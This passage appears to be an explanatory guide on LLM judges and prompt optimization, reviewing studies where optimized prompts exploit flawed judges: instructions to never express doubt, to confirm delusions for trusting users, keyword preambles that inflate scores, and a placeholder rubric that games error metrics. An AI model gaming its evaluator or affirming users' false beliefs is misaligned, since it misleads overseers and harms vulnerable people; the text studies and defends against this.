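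The bonus doesn't cancel completely, because a prompt can change how much the drafts resemble the judge's own writing. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. This suggests that part of its self-preference was a preference for a style, which a prompt can request. In PDO, Llama judged its own drafts, but the optimizer kept its lead when other models re-scored the answers.

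Self-preference can also make a pass/fail judge less informative even when it treats all prompts alike. The company's judge from the calibration table passes 94% of good drafts and 50% of bad ones, for a Youden's J of 0.44. Suppose the judge is more lenient with its own drafts and passes 75% of the bad ones. J falls to 0.19, and a real improvement of ten points raises the score by 1.9 points instead of 4.4. The judge still ranks the prompts correctly on average, but the company would need about five times as many messages to detect the difference.

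A judge from another model family avoids the most direct form of this problem, but it may be a worse judge in other ways.

### Testing a judge with altered drafts

The company can measure these biases on its own drafts without collecting quality labels for all of them. It could take 100 plain drafts and make two altered copies of each, one with headings and bullet points and one with padding. For a pairwise judge, it would compare each copy with the original in random order and compute

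bias = (wins for the altered copy − wins for the original) / number of pairs.

With 100 pairs and few ties, the margin of error is about 0.2, small enough to detect biases as large as most of those in Soumik's markdown test. Two staff members should also compare a few dozen pairs without knowing the purpose of the test, in case the formatting does make the replies easier to read.

For a pass/fail judge, the company can compare the pass rates of the originals and the copies. If padding raises the pass rate from 70% to 76%, any prompt that causes padding gains six points. With a J of 0.44, a prompt would otherwise have to raise the share of good drafts by about 14 percentage points to gain as much.

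None of the audits described here includes a judge model released after April 2026, and their results vary too much between models to assume a newer one is safe. The altered drafts can be reused, so the company should repeat the test whenever it changes the judge model or the judge prompt.

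## Prompts optimized against a flawed score: experiments with GEPA

A test with altered drafts can only measure biases that the company already suspects, and a prompt optimizer may find others. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran the optimizer GEPA on scores with known flaws. Many of the resulting prompts exploited the flaws, often through an explicit instruction to the task model. Biddulph and Carroll then tried deleting those instructions.

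### How GEPA works

GEPA starts with one prompt and collects revisions in a pool. As Agrawal, Tan and colleagues describe in *GEPA* (2025), it repeats four steps:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool.
2. Run the task model under it on a small batch of inputs and score the outputs.
3. Show a language model the prompt, inputs, outputs and scores, and ask it to revise the prompt. If the scoring also produces text, such as a judge's criticism, include that too.
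4. Run the same batch under the revised prompt. If the average score rises, score the new prompt on a separate validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

In step 1, GEPA considers every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation task, unless another prompt is at least as good on all tasks and better on some. It then picks one at random, with a probability proportional to the number of tasks on which that prompt has the top score. Suppose one of the shop's prompts has the top score on 30 validation messages, while another has a lower average but the top score on six messages about broken items. GEPA picks the first prompt five times as often, but it sometimes builds on the second and keeps what that prompt does well.

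On four benchmarks, this method raised a small model's average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the search always revised the current best prompt. Across six benchmarks, GEPA averaged 54.9 with about 3,900 runs of the task model. A reinforcement learning method, which changes the model's weights instead of its prompt, averaged 48.9 with 24,000 runs.

The developer supplies the score, which can come from an LLM judge. A noisy judge probably affects step 1 more than the final selection, because one overly favorable verdict can give a weak prompt the top score on a single message.

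### When the score rises and quality falls

A prompt's proxy score S and its true quality Q are both averages over many inputs and outputs. If E is the judge's average error, meaning the score it gives minus the score the output deserves, then for any prompt *p*

S(*p*) = Q(*p*) + E(*p*).

Wahi describes overoptimization as a change from one prompt *p* to another prompt *p′* with

S(*p′*) > S(*p*) and Q(*p′*) < Q(*p*).

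This requires E to rise by more than Q falls. The score can also rise while quality stays the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), for example, an optimized prompt filled its explanations with keywords that raised a judge's scores.

A constant error cancels out, but a prompt can raise E by producing more outputs that the judge overrates.

Wahi illustrates this with five possible outputs and two flawed scores, here treated as two judges:

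| Output | Share before optimization | True quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Judge 1 looks accurate before optimization, with an average score of 0.30 against a true average of 0.31. It badly overrates d and e, but a calibration set of 100 outputs would contain only about four of them. When Wahi shifted the outputs freely towards higher scores, true quality first rose to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 as d and e became common.

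Wahi also tried a restricted shift as a stand-in for prompt optimization. With judge 1, quality ended at 0.60, so the restriction helped. With judge 2, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.87 while quality fell from 0.31 to 0.04. Judge 2 overrates the most common output, so even a limited change did serious damage. The numbers are invented, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

### Two scores with known flaws

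In Biddulph and Carroll's first setting with judged text, the task model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, played a word game. It had to link two words through a chain in which each pair of neighbouring words appears in a set phrase, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"). It also had to list as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid.

GPT-5-mini read the whole answer and judged the links. An answer with any invalid link scored 0. A valid chain scored 1.0 for two words, 0.9 for three, and so on. The judge's instructions didn't penalize self-criticism, but the judge could reject a phrase because the answer said it "might not be widely recognized."

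True quality was the average of the same judge's score for the chain with the commentary removed and a second score, which was 1 if the answer genuinely criticized its own links and 0 if it didn't. Biddulph and Carroll counted answers without such criticism as reward hacking.

In the second setting, simulated users asked about false or far-fetched beliefs, such as that streetlights were watching them. Summaries of earlier conversations showed whether each user followed AI advice blindly or checked it. For sceptical users, the judge rewarded five qualities, including empathy and a realistic explanation, and penalized agreement with the belief. For trusting users, it rewarded only agreement. The measure of true quality applied the sceptical users' criteria to everyone, and agreeing with a trusting user's belief counted as hacking.

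The word-game judge's reaction to self-criticism may be unintended, but Biddulph and Carroll deliberately built the flaw into the second score. They wanted to imitate training on user feedback, where some people reward a model for agreeing with them.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 revised the prompts. They received the scores but no written feedback, so they had to infer what the judge scored highly.

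### High scores for worse answers

Optimization generally increased hacking and lowered true quality. The highest-scoring prompts had these results:

| | Proxy score | True quality | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Word chains** | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |
| **Advice to users** | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |

Both prompts are extreme cases, because they came from runs in which the optimizer was told to look for exploits and was shown answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning on the same flawed score. The average hacking rate for word chains after optimization was 47%.

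Confident commentary raised the judge's score for the word-chain answers by about 0.23 without improving the chains. Only 8% of answers earned the point for self-criticism, so a true quality of 0.24 implies that the chains alone scored about 2 × 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.40. The same judge gave the full answers, including the commentary, 0.63.

In the advice setting, true quality differed greatly between trusting and sceptical users. The two scores differ only for trusting users, who made up half of the total, so the overall gap of 0.37 means a gap of about 0.74 for them. The answers they received can have averaged at most about 0.26 in true quality, while those given to sceptical users averaged at least 0.66. An overall quality check could miss that the prompt serves sceptical users well and trusting users very badly.

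These exploits are easy to recognize in the prompts. The word-chain prompt tells the task model to call each link valid and "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer." The advice prompt tells it to check the user's history for signs of blind trust and, if there are any, to confirm the belief and never offer a psychological explanation. The prompt hacking in PrefPO's experiments was milder and mostly added restrictions that the criteria didn't require.

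### How often the prompt states the exploit

For each hacked answer, GPT-5 checked whether the prompt that produced it stated the exploit. Among word-chain prompts with high hacking rates, GPT-5 found the exploit stated for 93% of hacked answers when the optimizer was told to look for exploits. Biddulph and Carroll added that instruction to most of their runs because the revising models seemed unlikely to suggest hacking otherwise.

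The 93% is partly circular because the optimizer was asked to write exploits into the prompt. Without that request, only one of nine runs in each setting produced a hacking rate above 60%. In word chains, that run's prompts stated the exploit for only 32% of hacked answers. That is still far more than the 1% for which models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned the exploit in their written reasoning. But one run is very little evidence about what an ordinary prompt optimizer would do.

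Prompts with moderate hacking rates state the exploit less often. Biddulph and Carroll's counts imply that 60 word-chain prompts had hacking rates above 20%, and GPT-5 found the exploit in only 29 of them. In the advice setting, it found the exploit in 34 of 39 such prompts. Some of the other prompts may have left the exploit out because the task model already hacked fairly often without instructions. Failing to find a stated exploit is therefore only weak evidence that a prompt doesn't lead to hacking. Finding one is a strong warning, since 63 of the 67 prompts in which GPT-5 found a stated exploit across the two settings had hacking rates above 20%.

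Biddulph and Carroll checked the measuring judges against two human annotators, who each labelled 120 items without seeing the judges' answers. The items covered the two settings above and a third with multiple-choice questions. The judges agreed with the annotators on 88% of labels (kappa 0.76), and the annotators agreed with each other on 93% (kappa 0.85).

These averages include some weaker results. The judge that measured agreement with users' beliefs matched one annotator on 12 of 15 answers and the other on 10. The check also left out the judge that scored the word chains and the one that applied the five criteria for advice, so the measure of true quality depends partly on judges that nobody compared with people.

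The measured share of prompts that state the exploit also depends on the judge. Claude Opus 5 reread 63 word-chain prompts and disagreed with GPT-5 on 15. In 14 of those cases, Claude found an exploit that GPT-5 had not, so the true share may be higher than GPT-5 found.

### Deleting the exploit

To remove exploits, Biddulph and Carroll gave each optimized prompt to Gemini 3 Pro, described the exploit, and asked it to delete everything that encouraged it. They also tried a version that only defined hacking in general terms, as exploiting a flaw in the evaluation. The averages for word chains were:

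| | True quality | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimized prompt** | 0.39 | 47% |
| **Deletion with the exploit named** | 0.49 | 25% |
| **Deletion with a general definition** | 0.41 | 43% |

When the exploit was named, deletion cut hacking roughly in half. True quality improved because self-criticism was restored rather than because the chains got better. By the same calculation as before, the chains alone scored about 0.25 before deletion and 0.23 afterwards. This supports deletion as a way to remove an exploit without losing much else, at least in this game.

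The general definition failed because Gemini didn't flag lines such as "Do NOT include critique" as hacking. Its input included the prompt but not the messages in which users asked for criticism. In the advice setting, where agreeing with delusions is suspicious in any context, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

A support prompt could cause the same problem. Suppose the judge marks down drafts that describe a delivery date as uncertain, and the optimizer adds "always give a definite delivery date". Someone who reads only the prompt may think this is good service. An employee who knows how often parcels arrive late would see that some of those dates will be wrong.

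### What reading the prompt can miss

An exploit that the task model already uses may never appear in the prompt. In an earlier version of the word game, the model rarely criticized its own work under any prompt, so the optimizer didn't need to add an instruction against it. Biddulph's post *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026) suggests that a test for hacking may need to start with a model that doesn't already hack. Comparing the prompts' wording only reveals what the optimizer changed, so the company would also need to check drafts written with the original prompt.

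Some lines also encourage hacking indirectly. After Gemini deleted the main exploit from one advice prompt, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" remained, and the task model kept supporting delusions with pseudoscience. In the earlier word game, some prompts banned weak links but required every chain to have exactly three words. The task model usually met the length requirement with a weak link and didn't mention the weakness. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice such lines, but they didn't test this with people.

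One of their examples suggests that a second exploit can remain after Gemini deletes the lines against self-criticism. The word game asks for set phrases whose meaning goes beyond their individual words, but the edited prompt still described ordinary combinations such as "the car" as "acceptable and high-scoring". This looks like an exploit of the judge's leniency. The true-quality score would not detect it either, because the same judge scores the chains.

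Even a prompt with no suspicious lines can have effects that are hard to predict. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA in reverse to find prompt additions that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at competition maths. A prompt with irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut the model's accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of an answer, which only became clear from reading the outputs.

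Long prompts are harder to review, so Biddulph and Carroll also had Gemini propose passages to remove and measured how each shorter version scored. One word-chain prompt shrank from 1,787 characters to 663 and kept its ban on expressing doubt, while its score went from 0.63 to 0.65. Shortening a prompt makes it easier to see which lines contribute to the score, but their procedure required up to 10,000 outputs per prompt (up to 100 shorter versions, each tested on 100 inputs).

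The experiments used only one task model and exploits simple enough to describe in a sentence or two. More complicated exploits may be harder to spot. When a line in the prompt looks suspicious, the company can generate drafts for the same messages with and without it, and have staff compare them without knowing which is which. If the judge scores the drafts with the line higher but staff prefer those without it, the company should remove the line, even though the prompt's score will fall.

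## A judge inside production prompt optimization: a 2026 field report

Biddulph and Carroll knew the flaws in their scores before they started optimizing, but developers usually discover such flaws afterwards. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi describes failures from several months of prompt optimization for contract review, legal compliance and code quality. Wahi is the only author and the systems are private, so outsiders can't check the numbers. But Wahi explains each failure in enough detail for other teams to look for it in their own systems.

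### The test cases and their labels

Wahi's team had ten sets of test cases. Two cover commercial contracts (100 and 47 cases), seven cover compliance rules (9 to 19 cases each), and one covers the quality of 54 code repositories. All the models came from one family, and most results come from a single run.

The reference labels came from three sources:

- For compliance, human reviewers had recorded whether a contract clause broke the rules, which words were at fault, and why. The software scored the task model on each of these separately, and an LLM judge compared its reasons with the reviewer's.
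- For the two contract sets, each case had a written requirement, and an LLM judge decided whether the output met it.
- For code quality, senior engineers graded 15 repositories from 1 to 5. The team then tuned a model until its grades were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label the other 39.

In the optimization loop, one model diagnosed failures, a second proposed a small change to the prompt, and a third reviewed the wording of the change. Software ran fixed checks, applied the change, reran the cases, and undid the change if the pass rate fell. A separate loop tuned the prompt of the judge that graded code quality.

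### Learning the judge's vocabulary

The judge that compared reasons in the compliance work relied too much on standard wording. In one case, the task model and the human reviewer both flagged a revenue target in a services agreement. The model's stated reason was that the contractor couldn't control the target, while the reviewer's was that the target belonged in another type of contract. The judge failed the model's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase.

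The optimizer then changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the task model identified faulty clauses no more precisely than before. Nobody had specified these terms to the optimizer, which apparently inferred them from the failed cases and their verdicts.

Some of the new passes may be deserved, since the judge had been failing correct explanations. But a wrong explanation with the right preamble would probably pass too, so the score had become a poor measure of reasoning. The size of the jump is also uncertain because, unless Wahi pooled several sets, the two rates come from different numbers of cases. With 19 cases or fewer, 23.1% can only be 3 of 13, while 80.0% requires a total divisible by five.

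Separate scores made this failure easier to notice because only one of them rose. The shop could watch for the same pattern. If its judge gives higher scores to replies containing the phrase "in line with our returns policy", an optimizer might add it to every reply. If the accuracy score then rose suddenly, the shop would have reason to ask staff to read some drafts before accepting the new prompt.

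### A prompt with no rubric wins

The second failure happened in an early version of the loop that tuned the code-quality judge. A proposed change replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, "[...Core Rubrics...]". The judge then returned prose without the expected grade fields, so the software silently recorded a 3 for every quality.

This reduced the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's grades and the reference grades, from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the broken prompt.

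For example, suppose four repositories deserve grades of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives them 4, 4, 4 and 5. The judge's mean error is 1.25. Giving every repository a 3 has a mean error of only 0.5, even though it doesn't distinguish better repositories from worse ones.

Cohen's kappa would have exposed the problem, since it is zero for a judge that always gives the same grade. *AutoRefine* (2026), a method for tuning judges of code changes, uses a similar measure called Scott's pi. The software should also report how many outputs it couldn't read, and never replace a missing grade with a plausible one.

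Wahi's team also had the opposite problem. A revised prompt asked for a list, but the scoring script expected a different structure and crashed on outputs with correct answers. The whole run then stopped or the prompt scored 0%, depending on how the software handled the crash.

### A wrong label deletes correct rules

The third failure began with the software that imported the human reviewers' decisions. If a record lacked a particular string, the software labelled the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation.

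One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required, but the import labeled it "compliant". The task model correctly reported the missing clauses. The judge followed the label and marked this as a false alarm. The optimizer then treated the correct answer as an error and removed the tax rules from the prompt. This improved the prompt's agreement with the labels but made it worse at the task.

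A better judge wouldn't have prevented this, because the judge applied the label it was given. One wrong label also matters a lot in such small sets, where each case accounts for 5 to 11 percentage points. The shop could make the same mistake if it imported old customer ratings and counted every blank as "satisfied". Comparing some labels with the comments beside them would catch many such errors.

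### Six rounds of judge tuning

Wahi's team tried to make the code-quality judge less generous. In one case, the judge scored a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the service never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. A human expert gave it a 1.

The table shows the results on all 54 repositories. The counts of exact matches follow from Wahi's percentages:

| Round | Change to the judge prompt | Exact matches | Mean error |
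|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of grades | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum grades for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum grades for a second type of leak | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting the rubric failed and that changing the order of the output worked. Round 6 changed no wording in the rubric, so comparing it with round 5 isolates the effect of order. But the gain is only five matches over round 5, and three over the starting rubric. Even if the new order gained five matches and lost none, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Round 5 was also the worst of the six, so part of the gain over it may be a return to normal.

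The drop in mean error makes a real improvement more likely. Total error over the 54 repositories is about eight points lower than in round 5 and about five points lower than in round 1.

The earlier rounds are weak evidence against rewriting rubrics, because none of them changed the result by more than two matches. Other teams have had mixed results. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), none of four prompts brought GPT-4o-mini up to the level of a Qwen model, which reached a kappa of 0.72 with human labels. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.55 over about 50 revisions guided by human reviews. Kappa could vary by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt, so the researchers didn't pursue small changes.

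### Whether to ask for reasons first

A language model writes its output in order, so the score can depend on the reasons only if the reasons come first. If the score comes first, the model may justify the number it has already written.

Two studies found that it matters a lot whether a judge gives its reasons before or after its score. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), asking for the analysis first gave better results on 85% of the measures. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), one version of GPT-4 gave dialogues an average of 5.34 with reasons first and 3.26 with the score first. This shows that the order changed how strict the model was, but not which scores were more accurate.

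More recent evidence is more mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explanation, although some of the strongest models were unaffected. Yamauchi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning adds little when the criteria are already detailed. Zhang and colleagues got the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings by putting the verdict before the criticism. Their judges were fairly small models, and writing the criticism first may lead a weak model to the wrong verdict.

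*Agreement Without Alignment* compared six ways of presenting criteria to judges of medical answers. It reports the lowest agreement with doctors for the version that asked for an explanation first, but that version's wording also differed in other ways.

Many current models also reason internally before writing any output, which may make the order of the visible output matter less. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reducing this internal reasoning from medium to low changed neither the accuracy nor the leniency of ten judges, though these judges were given the correct answer. Wahi doesn't say how much the code-quality judge reasoned before answering.

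The support judge described earlier gives its verdicts before its feedback. The company can test the other order by moving one field and running both versions on its 100 labelled drafts.

### From 80% on 15 cases to 52% on 54

Wahi's team tuned the code-quality judge on 15 repositories, where it matched the reference grades 80% of the time. The same prompt matched only 51.9% on all 54. Wahi calls this overfitting, meaning that the prompt had adapted to the tuning cases and worked less well on others. (One passage of the report gives the number of tuning cases as ten.)

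The 54 include the 15 that engineers had graded. If the judge matched 12 of those 15 in both tests, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. But the team hadn't tuned the judge on those 39, and their labels came from a model instead of engineers.

The change of labels alone could account for much of the drop. If all grades are whole numbers and the labelling model is never off by more than one point, its average error of 0.3 means it gives the wrong grade to 30% of repositories. A judge that is right 80% of the time would then match those labels on only 56–62% of repositories, if the two models' errors are independent. The true figure could be higher if the models make the same mistakes, or lower if the labelling model was less accurate outside the 15 repositories used to tune it. Having engineers grade another 15 repositories would distinguish between the two explanations.

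Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They graded how faithfully models had turned structured facts into sentences, then tuned a judge prompt on 540 of these grades using DeepSeek V4 Pro. After the tuning, DeepSeek's agreement with their own grades on 108 held-out items fell from 0.555 to 0.350, measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more.

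With the same prompt, four other judges scored about as well on the held-out items as on the tuning items. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.776 to 0.755, and Kimi K3 stayed at 0.71. The prompt may therefore have adapted to DeepSeek's particular mistakes on the tuning items. A team that tunes its judge should set aside some human labels and use them only at the end.

### What the safeguards caught

Wahi counts 13 rejected or reversed changes in about 50 rounds of optimization:

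| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| New text told the task model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added more than one example | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The task model passed a case that no honest answer could pass | 1 |

Rerunning the cases caught six changes, more than any other check. All six had passed the fixed checks and a model's review of their wording, but one lowered the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi notes that rerunning unchanged prompts typically moved the result by up to one case, so a drop of one case could be noise.

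The edit limits allowed one new example and usually two edited instructions per round. Both rejections for extra examples happened because the team's instructions to the optimizer allowed three. Such limits are still a sensible precaution. *SkillOpt* (2026), a method for revising written instructions for AI agents, also limits edits, because unrestricted rewrites can delete useful rules. *AutoRefine* caps the length of judge prompts and requires each new reason to fail an output to be paired with a reason to pass one, so that the judge doesn't become steadily stricter.

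But counting edits doesn't limit how much text changes. In a later paper, Wahi points out that one edit can replace a large block and many small edits can add up. Deleting the whole rubric could count as a single edit.

A format check can catch that kind of damage by confirming that the software can still read the prompt and that the prompt still specifies the same output fields. It's unclear whether this check caught the placeholder. Wahi's table lists it as an automatic rejection, but Wahi writes elsewhere in the report that only a human audit found it.

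Output checks are also useful, but they can be too strict. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran GEPA, TextGrad and a third optimizer on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose by 21 to 34 percentage points, but the optimized prompts also made the task model write out its reasoning before the required JSON, so 14% to 47% of responses reached the 200-token limit before giving an answer.

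Han and Kim then rejected every prompt that broke any other requirement more often than the original did. This eliminated all 21 optimized candidates and the entire gain in accuracy. The check had found a real problem, but raising the limit to 1,024 tokens was a better solution, because it made every response readable and increased accuracy further.

Held-out cases contributed less in Wahi's work because most sets were too small. The team held out cases only from sets with at least 20, which excluded all seven compliance sets. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement generalizes, but the held-out gain is only two cases.

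Even testing on a large held-out set could have missed the keyword preamble and the deleted tax rules. The same judge would have rewarded the preamble on new cases, and the same import error could have affected the labels for those cases. Wahi's format checks and edit limits weren't designed to catch either problem. A contract reviewer who read the prompt's added and deleted lines would have been more likely to catch them.

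## Collecting human labels when standards shift and people disagree

Reviewers need to know what a good output looks like to catch a judge's mistakes, but they often work that out only as they read. They may therefore be tempted to skip labelling and revise a prompt until its outputs look right.

### Revising prompts without labels

He, Naphade and Huang (2025) tested this habit in *Prompting in the Dark*. Twenty people, mostly graduate students, wrote prompts telling GPT-4o how to rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale. Each tried to get ratings that matched their own view of the tweets.

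Participants worked in PromptingSheet, a Google Sheets add-on with separate sheets for describing the task, writing rules for each rating and collecting example tweets. The add-on turned these into a prompt and had GPT-4o label a sample of 10 or 50 tweets. Participants read the labels, revised the prompt and tried again, at least four times. They rated 50 other tweets by hand only after these revisions, and He and colleagues scored every version of the prompt against those ratings.

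After four revisions, average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 55.3%. Accuracy improved for nine participants, fell for ten and stayed the same for one. Some of the individual changes are noise, since a single tweet changes a participant's accuracy by two percentage points, but a large typical gain would have shown up in the average. Participants still rated the tool's help in improving their prompts at 6.4 out of 7.

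Reading more outputs may have helped. By the end of the session, accuracy had risen for six of the ten people who saw 50 tweets per round and three of the ten who saw 10. But the group that saw 10 started with more accurate prompts (56.4% against 52.0%), so it had less room to improve.

GPT-4o's explanations of its labels seem to have done harm. Accuracy rose for 7 of the 12 people who worked without them, but for only 2 of the 8 who read them. The readers also agreed more with each other in their ratings (average pairwise kappa of 0.33, against 0.19 in the other group). He et al. suspect that the explanations pulled people towards the model's view. This could also explain why the readers' first prompts scored higher (59% against 51%). They wrote those prompts before seeing any explanations, but gave the ratings used to score them afterwards.

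Automatic optimization did no better. He and his colleagues ran DSPy, a framework that includes several prompt optimizers, on the participants' prompts and examples. Each person had labelled about 11 examples by the end of a session. The four methods they tried reached 52.8% to 53.5% accuracy, slightly below the 54.6% of the participants' own final prompts. With 11 examples, the result on a single example changes a prompt's measured accuracy by nine points, so an optimizer can hardly distinguish a better prompt from one that scored well by chance.

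"Prompting in the Dark" recommends labelling 50 to 100 items before revising anything. It suggests that the software hide these labels and show only the accuracy, so that early labels don't stop people from changing their minds. If the shop's staff tuned the judge prompt by reading the judge's verdicts and fixing whatever looked wrong, they too would be revising a prompt without labels to check it against.

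### Criteria that change during grading

Labelling first has its own problem, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs leads them to discover new criteria and change old ones.

They noticed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks. A language model suggests criteria, which the developer can edit. For each criterion, the model then writes several versions of a check, as Python code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches these marks. It reports the share of bad outputs that the checks catch (specificity) and the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail (one minus sensitivity).

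Shankar and colleagues first compared EvalGen with a system that chose its criteria automatically. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones, while the other system's nine checks caught 49%. Both systems wrongly failed 39% of the good ones, so Youden's J was 0.34 for EvalGen and 0.10 for the other system. The researchers wrote EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of them also labelled the descriptions, which probably helped EvalGen's score. On a second task, using medical transcripts, the two systems did equally well.

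Nine practitioners then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The task model had to extract up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets. At least five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and at least five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing many mixed answers, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of them also said twice that they had failed an output only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

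Two others both had a rule against hashtags but meant different things by it. One didn't want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike" at all, while the other wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave them the same check, which suited only the second.

Some of this drift is learning, which improves the grades. The change from "all" to "most" is more worrying because the participants may have lowered their standard to fit what the model could do. In a prompt search, this could hide a decline in quality. For example, an employee who has read fifty drafts with overconfident delivery dates may see nothing wrong with the next one.

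The study had only nine participants and one main task, so it can't show how common criteria drift is. Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because each new prompt or model can produce outputs that nobody has considered.

Later work studies similar changes in other settings. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) compares people's ratings of AI-generated ideas from two periods, using control ideas to separate changes in the ideas from changes in the raters' standards. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a training method that adds criteria as new errors appear, often including rules against gaming the score, such as a ban on listing too many things. Even settled criteria can go out of date. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge that comes to agree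 less with people because policies or cases have changed.

### When both verdicts are reasonable

Suppose the shop's parcels usually take three days, and a draft tells a customer, "Your parcel should arrive by Friday." An employee could reasonably call this accurate, or call it a promise the policy doesn't support. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most labelling forms still make people pick one verdict, and they may pick a different one than an LLM judge would.

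This can make the shop choose the wrong judge. Suppose it wants to hold back every draft that could reasonably fail, but staff who have to pick one verdict give borderline drafts the benefit of the doubt:

| Drafts | Staff label | What the shop wants | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **60 clearly accurate** | Pass | Send | Passes 60 | Passes 60 |
| **20 borderline** | Pass | Hold back | Passes 20 | Fails 20 |
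| **20 clearly false** | Fail | Hold back | Fails 15, passes 5 | Fails 20 |

Judge B makes the right decision on every draft, while judge A lets through 25 of the 40 that the shop wants to hold back. But the shop would choose A, because A agrees with 95 of the 100 labels and B with 80. A second labeller wouldn't reveal the problem, because all the staff resolve the doubt the same way.

Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with "response sets", in which raters select every verdict they find reasonable. For example, when the models rated the fluency of news summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest on one measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo made that estimate 28 percentage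 points worse.

These results rest partly on assumptions. The datasets held only forced labels, so Guerdan and colleagues had to guess how often a person who chose one verdict would also have accepted the other, and they tried a range of values. They could measure this directly for the judges. When a judge rated a summary not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also accept "fluent" as reasonable ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model.

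The simplest remedy is to tell raters what to do when in doubt, or to add a clearly defined "maybe". The shop's judge prompt already has a rule for requirements that a draft meets only in part. Where no rule fits, staff can tick both verdicts. This takes more thought per draft, but only some drafts need it. Guerdan and colleagues found that labelling 100 items both ways, with a single verdict and with a response set (every verdict the rater finds reasonable), worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

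People can also disagree when each of them is sure. The average kappa between pairs of participants in *Prompting in the Dark* was only 0.25, because people read sentiment differently. The shop can't let each employee apply a personal refund policy, so a manager has to decide what counts as accurate. Politeness may have no single right answer, so the shop could keep both labels and report how often staff disagreed.

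### Three judges and three law students

LLM judges may agree on questions that divide people, which makes their verdicts look more trustworthy than they are. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*. GPT-5.4 wrote legal assessments of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. Three senior law students and three judge models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated how comprehensively each assessment covered the four steps of the court's legal test, from 1 to 5, or 0 for a missing step. They had the court's own assessment for comparison.

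Raina and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

Its values mean the same as kappa's, but it also works with more than two raters. On an ordered scale, it can treat a 1 and a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 and a 5.

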